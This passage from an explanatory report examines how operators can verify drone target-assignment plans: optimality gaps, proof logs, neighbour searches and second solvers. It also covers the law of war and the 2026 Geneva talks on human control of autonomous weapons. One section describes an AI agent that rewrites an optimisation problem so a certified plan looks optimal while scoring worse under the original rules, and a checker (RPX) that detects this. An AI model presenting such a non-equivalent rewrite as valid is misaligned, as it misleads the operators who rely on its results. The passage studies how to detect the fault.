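In other cases, a large gap did indicate that a better plan existed. *Concurrent Space-Based Observer Placement and Scheduling for Cislunar Space Domain Awareness* (2026) used the commercial solver Gurobi to place and schedule satellites that watch the space between the Earth and the Moon. Gurobi reached a gap of 0.5 per cent within its time limit on only three of 40 problems, and some gaps were above 100 per cent. In one group of problems, a second method found better schedules whenever Gurobi's gap was above 122 per cent, with improvements of up to 107 per cent.

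That second method also produced a number that an operator could easily mistake for a bound on all schedules. It applies only to the schedules the method considers, so a better schedule outside that selection could exceed it. Before relying on a gap, the operator needs to know that the bound covers every feasible plan and the real objective function. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, for instance, guarantees an optimum only for a linear substitute for that function.

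### Proof logs for integer programs

If a solver closes the gap completely, it reports the plan as optimal, and the operator has to trust that result. Exact solvers are long programs, and most use rounded arithmetic, so they can make errors. *A Safe Computational Framework for Integer Programming applied to Chvátal's Conjecture* (2018) points out that most solvers produce no output that would let someone else check the result. The paper is about *integer programs*, optimisation problems with linear formulas in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Solvers for weapon-target assignment often work on problems of this form.

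The remedy is *proof logging*, in which the solver records each step of its argument for another program to check. The branch-and-bound search described earlier split the plans into five groups, so the log for Plan 2 could list each group with the limit on the score in that group.

A checker confirms that the cases cover every plan and recalculates the five limits. It doesn't need the solver's method for choosing the order in which to split the plans, although that method contains most of a solver's sophistication.

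*Verifying Integer Programming Results* (2016) introduced a format for such logs. A log is a sequence of statements, which the checker verifies one at a time with a few simple rules. The format is simple enough that a programmer who knows nothing about solvers can write a checker or read through an existing one. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (2023) uses automated logic solvers to check the logs instead.

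The drawback of a proof log is its length. When Ahuja and colleagues proved the plan for 80 weapons and 80 targets optimal, their search visited 44,905 groups of plans, and a log would have had to account for all of them. Designers can also move work between the solver and the checker. *A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (2021) describes this shift in programs that solve logic puzzles: early proofs were very easy to check but hard to produce, and modern ones are easy to produce but harder to check. For a strike plan, the total time matters because the operator has to wait for both the solver and the checker.

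### A valid proof for the wrong problem

The operator also needs to know that the log is for the right problem. According to the 2018 framework, a checker verifies the result for the problem written in the certificate file, and a programming error can make that problem differ from the intended one. The framework therefore includes a separate program, written in the proof software Coq, to check the input.

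This matters more now that AI agents rewrite optimisation problems to make them faster to solve. Suppose the four drones are allowed to stay on the ground, and an agent limits each target to one drone, which turns the task into the easy pairing problem. The best plan is then D2 to A, D1 to B and D4 to C, with a score of 152. A rule validator would accept this plan and a price certificate would prove it optimal for the rewritten problem, but Plan 2 scores 10 points more under the original rules.

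Bai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RPX*, built a checker for this kind of fault. It takes the original problem, the rewritten one and a certificate, and accepts only if every feasible answer to either problem can be converted into a feasible answer to the other that is at least as good. The agent's version fails because it contains no plan that scores as high as Plan 2. The rewritten problem may still leave out answers if it keeps others at least as good, so an agent can simplify a great deal without breaking the rule.

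Bai and colleagues used an AI agent to rewrite 240 standard test problems, some with more than a million variables, and their checker certified all 240 rewritten versions. The median check took 0.3 seconds, and 95 per cent took no more than about 10 seconds. These times exclude producing the certificates. In a separate test, the checker rejected all 12,544 certificates known to be invalid. A user has to trust the checker's reading of the two problems, its arithmetic and its rules, but can ignore the agent's explanation.

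A check like this takes the original problem as given, so it can't detect errors in it. If the table lists D2's kill probability against A as 0.8 but the true value is 0.1, the prices that sum to 162 still pass, because they certify the best plan for that table. The remaining tests in this section have the same limitation, since they all score plans with the planner's own values, probabilities and rules.

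### Scoring the neighbouring plans

Many planners issue no certificate or bound, but a short program can still search the *neighbouring plans* for a better one. A neighbouring plan changes the proposed plan by moving one drone to another target or swapping the targets of two drones.

Plan 1 has the eight single moves counted earlier, and there are six pairs of drones to swap. That makes 14 calculations, one of which only returns Plan 1, since D1 and D2 both attack A. The other 13 give these results:

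| Change to Plan 1 (score 140) | Score |
|---|---|
| Swap D1 and D3 | 162 |
| Move D1 to B | 155.6 |
| Move D2 to B | 136.2 |
| Swap D3 and D4 | 136 |
| Any of the other nine | 110 to 133.6 |

The best neighbour is Plan 2, which scores higher than Plan 1. The operator can confirm in a few steps that it is feasible and scores 162, so they don't need to trust the program that found it. The test would have caught the fault that people reviewing Plan 1 are least likely to see.

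This check is also very fast. For 20 drones and 10 targets, it requires 180 calculations for single moves and at most 190 for swaps. Mammadov and colleagues observe that each move affects at most two targets, so the program recalculates only two numbers. The same holds for swaps. Even with 200 drones and 100 targets, there are fewer than 40,000 neighbouring plans, which a computer can score in a fraction of a second.

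Passing the test proves much less than failing it, because a plan that no swap can improve may still not be the best one. Suppose three drones must each attack a different target, and each flies 5 minutes to its assigned target, 4 minutes to the next target in a circular order and 9 minutes to the one after. The plan's total flight time is 15 minutes. If any two drones swap targets, one flies 4 minutes and the other 9, which raises the total to 18. If all three drones move on to the next target at once, the total falls to 12.

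Ahuja and colleagues designed their heuristic to find changes of this kind, using chains of exchanges among up to eight targets. Most of the useful exchanges it found were simple swaps, and its final plans were within 0.006 per cent of the optimum on every test problem. This suggests that plans that pass the swap test are often good, at least when the weapons are as similar as those in the test problems.

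The test also adds nothing if the planner has already run it. The algorithm of Mammadov and colleagues stops when no single drone can improve the plan by moving, so a test of single moves will find no improvement, even if the plan is far from the best. An operator who sees "no better neighbour found" should know which neighbours the planner had already tried.

### A second solver

A second solver, written by other people using another method, can find better plans that are very different from the first one. If it finds a plan with a higher score, the operator can confirm that score and reject the first plan.

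*An Exact Branch-Price-and-Cut Algorithm for the Vehicle Routing Problem with Floating Targets* compares a new exact method with one that other researchers had built. Both methods proved their answers optimal on ten problems, and the values matched on all ten. This agreement is good evidence that both programs were correct, but the comparison didn't improve any plan.

On five other problems, neither method proved its plan optimal. On two of them, a faster and less strict version of the new method lowered the best known total, from 87.57 to 80.54 and from 139.59 to 110.08. An operator holding the older plan for the second problem would have had no sign that a plan with a 21 per cent lower total existed. A second solver is therefore most useful when the first one has stopped early.

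Agreement between two heuristics is weaker evidence than it seems, because both can fail on the same problems. If each misses the best plan on 5 per cent of problems, and their failures are independent, both fail on one problem in 400. But some problems are hard for most methods, so joint failures can be more common. Two greedy planners, for example, would both return Plan 1. Two teams can also misread the same written description in the same way. Similarly, Bai and colleagues note that when numerical runs of an original and a rewritten problem agree, this tests only those particular results and doesn't show that the two versions are equivalent.

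The operator waits for the slower of the two solvers, or sets a deadline and takes the better plan available by then. The larger burden falls on whoever pays for the second program and keeps both up to date when the rules change. The operator also has to trust that the two programs are independent, because the screen doesn't show whether they are. Both may use the same commercial solver or the same code for reading input, or the same person may have worked on both.

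### Testing the planner before anyone uses it

Engineers can also test a planner beforehand on problems whose best plans they already know. This takes none of the operator's time during the mission.

There are several ways to get known answers for the tests. For small problems, a program can score every plan. For problems with one drone per target, a price certificate proves the answer, and for identical drones the greedy rule gives it. Testing only on identical drones is risky, because a greedy planner would pass every test and then return Plan 1 for the four-drone example. The tests have to include drones that differ in the way the real ones do.

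Test sets also go out of date. *Accelerating Column Generation in Highly Degenerate Integer Programming Problems with Template Pricing* (2026) gives the example of the *generalized assignment problem*, in which each task goes to one worker and each worker has limited capacity. Software now solves each of the 60 classic problems, which date to at least 1994, within a second. A set of 57 harder ones is still difficult, although researchers have found answers to all of them with gaps below 0.1 per cent. In 2023 another group added 1,735 problems designed to differ from each other in as many measurable ways as possible. Random problems tend to resemble each other, so a planner can pass thousands of them without being tested on the kind it fails on.

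The number of tests limits what a perfect test record proves. If a planner finds the best plan in 300 tests out of 300, its failure rate on similar problems is probably below 1 per cent, because a planner that failed more often would pass all 300 less than 5 per cent of the time. This bound applies only to problems similar to the tests. A planner tested on the earlier kill probabilities, between 0.60 and 0.90, might never have been tested with a weapon like D2, which is good against one target and nearly useless against the others.

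The same engineers should test the checking programs by feeding them plans with deliberate faults, as Bai and colleagues did with invalid certificates. If a neighbour test never finds anything, the planner may be excellent or the test may be broken.

With testing alone, the operator trusts the people who chose the test problems and those who decided that the problems resembled the coming mission. The operator also trusts that the planner in use is the version that was tested. An update that makes the planner faster by stopping its search earlier could turn a Plan 2 into a Plan 1, and the old test results would not show it.

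## What law and military policy expect the human to verify

A certificate or a second solver can show whether a plan scores highest under the planner's own formula. No law requires an attacker to use the highest-scoring plan, but the law of war protects civilians, and some of its rules depend on whether a better plan existed.

The main rules are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Most of them apply to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". An operator who approves an assignment plan decides upon attacks, and so does the commander who ordered the mission. The staff who drew up the target list helped to plan them. The planning software has no duties, because the law binds states and people.

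| Duty in Article 57 | Paragraph | What the person has to look at |
|---|---|---|
| Verify that the target is a military objective | 2(a)(i) | Evidence about that target |
| Refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive | 2(a)(iii) | The expected harm and military advantage of that attack |
| Choose means and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm | 2(a)(ii) | Other ways of attacking the same target |
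| Choose the least dangerous of several objectives that offer a similar advantage | 3 | Other targets that could replace this one |
| Cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to break these rules | 2(b) | What happens after launch |

### Duties that an operator can meet target by target

Attackers must do "everything feasible" to verify that each target is a military objective. An operator can check the evidence for each target on the list. This check doesn't depend on which drone goes where, so it is the same for Plan 1 and Plan 2 in the four-drone example.

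However, the answer can go out of date. In the earlier timetable, D2 needs 27 minutes to reach target A. A tank will still be a military objective when the drone arrives, but other targets may not be. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use before the strike. For this reason, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes limiting autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships.

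Judging proportionality means comparing the civilian harm an attack is expected to cause with the military advantage it is expected to bring. An operator can do this for each target if the screen shows an estimate of the harm, but it is harder to decide what counts as one attack. When Britain, Germany and several other states joined Additional Protocol I, they declared that they would measure the advantage of an attack as a whole, not of its separate parts. By that reading, someone who approves 20 pairings at once may be deciding on a single attack, and would need to see the total expected harm as well as the estimate for each pairing.

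### Duties that require a second plan

Suppose target C is a bridge beside some houses, while A and B are in open country. D4 carries a large warhead, and staff expect it to kill three civilians if it attacks the bridge. They expect D3, which has a smaller warhead, to kill one. Plan 2 sends D4 to C. The table compares Plan 2 with two of its neighbouring plans.

| Plan | Score | Expected civilian deaths |
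|---|---|---|
| Plan 2 | 162 | 3 |
| Plan 2 with D3 and D4 swapped | 156 | 1 |
| Plan 2 with D4 sent to A, so that nobody attacks C | 142 | 0 |

An operator who sees only Plan 2 can verify that the bridge is a military objective and may reasonably judge that three expected deaths are not excessive. But attackers must also take all feasible precautions in choosing the means of attack, and Plan 2 does not show that a different drone could attack the same bridge with a third of the expected deaths.

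Whether the operator must accept the swap is a matter of judgement, because the swap lowers the chance of destroying C from 60 to 50 per cent and the chance of destroying A from 90 to 88 per cent. Article 57 does not set a value in points for a life, but a planner that subtracts a penalty for each expected death uses one. Of the three plans in the table, it will rank Plan 2 highest if the penalty is below 3 points, the swap if it is between 3 and 14, and the plan that spares the bridge if it is above 14. Whoever set the penalty has then made much of the legal judgement, possibly weeks before the operator sees a plan.

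The duty to choose the least dangerous objective is even harder to check. Suppose a second bridge, two kilometres away in open fields, carries the same supply road, so that destroying either would stop the traffic. If the staff put only the bridge beside the houses on the target list, moving drones between listed targets, as a neighbour test does, can't reveal the alternative. The people who compile the list have to make this comparison, and an operator who receives the list can do little more than ask whether they did.

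Changes after launch can undo a choice that somebody made properly. If the operator approves the swap and D3 is then shot down, software that reassigns a lost drone's target may send D4 to the bridge. The expected deaths would then go back up to three without anyone having decided to accept them. The duty to cancel or suspend an attack would apply, but only a person who knows about the change and still has contact with the drone can carry it out.

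### Which states are bound

Additional Protocol I has more than 170 parties, including Russia, Ukraine, Britain and China. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Türkiye never joined.

Customary law, the rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it, also binds states outside the treaty. A 2005 ICRC study counts all the duties in the first table as customary. The United States accepts that it must take feasible precautions and refrain from disproportionate attacks, but it has said that the duty to choose the least dangerous objective is not customary law. The law may therefore require an American operator to consider which drone attacks the bridge, but not whether attacking the other bridge would suffice.

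### US Directive 3000.09

In the United States, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that the people who command or operate autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any use of force. The directive dates from 2012, and the department revised it in January 2023. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (September 2026) still cited the 2023 version.

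The directive doesn't define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for talks in Geneva, the United States explained that human judgement requires broad involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control of it.

To let operators make informed decisions, the directive requires an interface that is "readily understandable to trained operators", gives feedback on the system's status and has clear procedures for turning functions on and off. The guidance to bidders for the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator has a similar aim. The directive's requirements are useful, but a screen that shows Plan 1 clearly, with the status of every drone and a working stop button, could meet them all without showing Plan 2.

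How the directive classifies the software also depends on who selects the targets. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, while an autonomous weapon can select them itself. A fleet that attacks targets from an operator's list is probably semi-autonomous, even if software decides which drone attacks which target. It would then not need the review by senior officials that the directive requires for many autonomous weapons.

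### The text agreed in Geneva in September 2026

Since 2014, parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed whether autonomous weapons need their own rules. The 1980 treaty bans or restricts weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers. A group of government experts finished a three-year round of these talks early on 5 September 2026, though the official date is 4 September because the chair stopped the clock that evening. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the 128 parties agreed on a non-binding text that could lead to international rules.

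The text says that human control and judgement are necessary for complying with the law of war, but states argued until the last night about what that involves. A December 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". During the final week, Human Rights Watch (2026) asked states to keep several concrete measures in the draft, including the ability to deactivate a system and assurances that only a human can change its targets and mission parameters. It also wanted the word "human" attached to both "judgement" and "control".

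OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, an eyewitness account by a South Korean campaigner, describes how the phrase "human judgment and control" became "control and human judgment". The United States wanted the new wording, and Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea supported it. Ireland, Norway, Pakistan, Brazil and China preferred the old wording. Egypt objected that control means something only if somebody exercises judgment first, and that if control came first in the phrase, states could claim to comply by fitting a safety device to the machine.

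Ireland and Norway did win one addition. Under the final text, however control is exercised, people "need to exercise judgement to determine those measures necessary" to comply with the law of war, and must carry them out in practice. For an assignment plan, this addition is more useful than the argument over word order. Choosing the drone with the smaller warhead is such a measure, and people can't determine that it is necessary without knowing the option exists.

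Other changes weakened the text for an operator who wants to understand a plan. According to the automatic transcript in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair presented a new draft on 3 September in which he had amended one paragraph because "an understanding is difficult to ensure", so that states would now ensure only that "it can be understood". Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version, after the last round of negotiation, contains no references to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. The ICRC had called the requirement for adequate predictability and reliability essential to meaningful human control.

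Traceability would have helped most with a plan like Plan 1. An investigator with a full record could find out whether the planner evaluated Plan 2 and whether it ran out of time. Explainability would have helped less, because Plan 1 comes with an explanation that sounds reasonable.

It is also unclear whether the text covers a planner that works from a fixed target list. The ICRC, Pakistan, Brazil, Austria, Norway and Bangladesh wanted the phrase "group of specific targets" instead of "specific group of targets", according to OhmyNews. Pakistan feared that people who merely fit a profile, such as wearing a uniform or carrying a weapon, could count as a specific group, which would leave machines that choose victims by profile outside the definition.

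The final text kept the phrase "specific group of targets". In the transcript published by the United Nations, the chair says it means a grouping that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined themselves. If the system chooses from a category or class of targets, the definition of an autonomous weapon covers it. An operator who approves "attack A, B and C" has determined the group, which suggests that the software pairing drones with those three targets is outside the definition, and so outside the section on human control. An order to "attack any tank in this valley" would bring the software inside the definition. However, the chair also said that the definition depends on what a system can do, so software that can carry out both kinds of order might count as an autonomous weapon even when an operator gives it a list.

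Türkiye joined the consensus with reservations. It said that the references to control and human judgement do not create a legal standard beyond the existing law of war or require constant direct control in every phase. It also said that the text allows autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human authorised beforehand. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and it added that agreeing to the text did not mean accepting its wording as settled customary law.

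### What the November conference decided

The experts had recommended that the convention's Seventh Review Conference endorse their text and decide how to continue. The conference met in Geneva and ended early on 21 November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the conference gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether that instrument should be legally binding. It is unclear whether the conference formally endorsed the September text.

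According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Decisions under the convention need consensus, so a single state can block them. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement". The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a mandate to negotiate a treaty, which 163 states had called for in a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier.

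Until at least 2028, the September text has only political weight, and an operator's legal duties still come from Article 57, customary law and national rules. The new group will consider, among other things, whether the existing law needs development. According to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*, Britain's defence minister Luke Pollard described this task to parliament and said that Britain would use such weapons with "context-appropriate human involvement".

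### The Washington hearing

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a group of members of the US House of Representatives, heard five witnesses on military AI. The official notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists decision-support systems alongside autonomous targeting tools. The hearing is therefore relevant to target-assignment software, which recommends attacks and leaves the decision to a person.

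Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said that in many cases the person making the final decision lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. She also doubted that someone supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation in time to prevent harm. She said that AI had shortened decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that this speed makes it hard to determine afterwards whether a person really exercised judgement before a strike.

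Time is only part of the problem for an operator reviewing an assignment plan. An extra ten minutes would help the operator verify that the bridge is a military objective, but would probably do much less to reveal Plan 2. In the experiments, people who could look at a tour for as long as they liked made much the same errors as people who had two seconds.

Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, suggested that the debate focus less on how autonomous a system is and more on whether it relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular environment and whether anyone can audit its decisions later. He warned that a small change in a statistical system's input can change its output substantially.

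Planners that use no machine learning can also switch plans abruptly, as when a slightly higher kill probability for D2 makes a different plan the best one. With these planners, though, anyone can recalculate both plans' scores and see why the plan changed. Chapa's question about auditing therefore distinguishes an exact solver from a language model better than any measure of autonomy does.

The hearing also raised the question of who would discover a pattern of bad approvals. In May 2026, the Defense Department's inspector general had found that the programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff, funding for its data platform had ended, and its senior steering committee had stopped meeting. Klasing said the military has limited ability to tell whether AI contributes to wrongly targeting civilians.

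### What an approval has to cover

Governments, lawyers and campaigners disagree about how much a person must verify before approving an attack. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair of the Geneva talks asked states in 2025 whether people could exercise control indirectly, before the system selects a target.

Türkiye's statement and the 2018 American explanation both amount to a yes. *Command Responsibility* (2021), a law journal article, gives the reasoning that commanders never directly control each engagement. They are responsible for the broader control of their operations and for their forces' compliance with the law, so human control should mean the control that responsible command requires. A commander could then approve the objectives and limits, and rely on earlier testing to show that the planner stays within them. The American directive also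 requires realistic testing before a weapon enters service.

The experiments on operators give this position some support. If people rarely notice a poor plan, making them approve each pairing may add delay and little else. In a demonstration in Sweden in January 2026, people approved limits but no target. According to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, they set the parameters and started the system, and a drone then ranked the objects it found, chose an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and bombed it. That was harmless on an empty test range, but a test can't establish who will be standing next to a vehicle on a particular day, and the duty to judge each attack depends on facts of that kind.

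A joint report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2020), asks how humans can keep their necessary role in decisions to use force "in specific attacks". *Operationalising human control*, an article on the Australian military website Grounded Curiosity, goes further, arguing that human input in earlier phases "cannot substitute" for control during use. The user must understand both the weapon and its surroundings, and the system may have to run at human speed.

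This fits the duties that an operator can meet target by target, and it is the safer rule where civilians are near. It would also give up much of the speed that armed forces buy planners for, since 40 attacks at two minutes each take 80 minutes. And it doesn't solve the problem of the bridge, because an operator could make a careful, informed decision about each of the three targets in Plan 2 and still never learn that D3 could replace D4.

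Others doubt that an approval given under such conditions should count as verification at all. Of the witnesses, Mysyshyn comes closest to this view. The international campaign Stop Killer Robots argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful responsibility requires meaningful human control, and that users' functional understanding of a system is a key part of that control. Neither was discussing assignment plans, but the argument easily extends to them. If an operator could not compare Plan 2 with the swap, a signature on Plan 2 is evidence that the operator checked the targets, but not that anyone minimised the harm.

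A commander probably couldn't avoid responsibility under Article 57 by buying software that shows only one plan. The article requires feasible precautions, which many states interpret as those that are practically possible in the circumstances at the time. An operator with 30 seconds and a single plan on the screen can't feasibly compare alternatives. But the force that chose the software had months, and a program can score every neighbouring plan for 200 drones, for civilian harm as well as for value, in a fraction of a second. When the comparison is that quick, a force that leaves it out will find it hard to argue that it took all feasible precautions, whichever of its members pressed the button.
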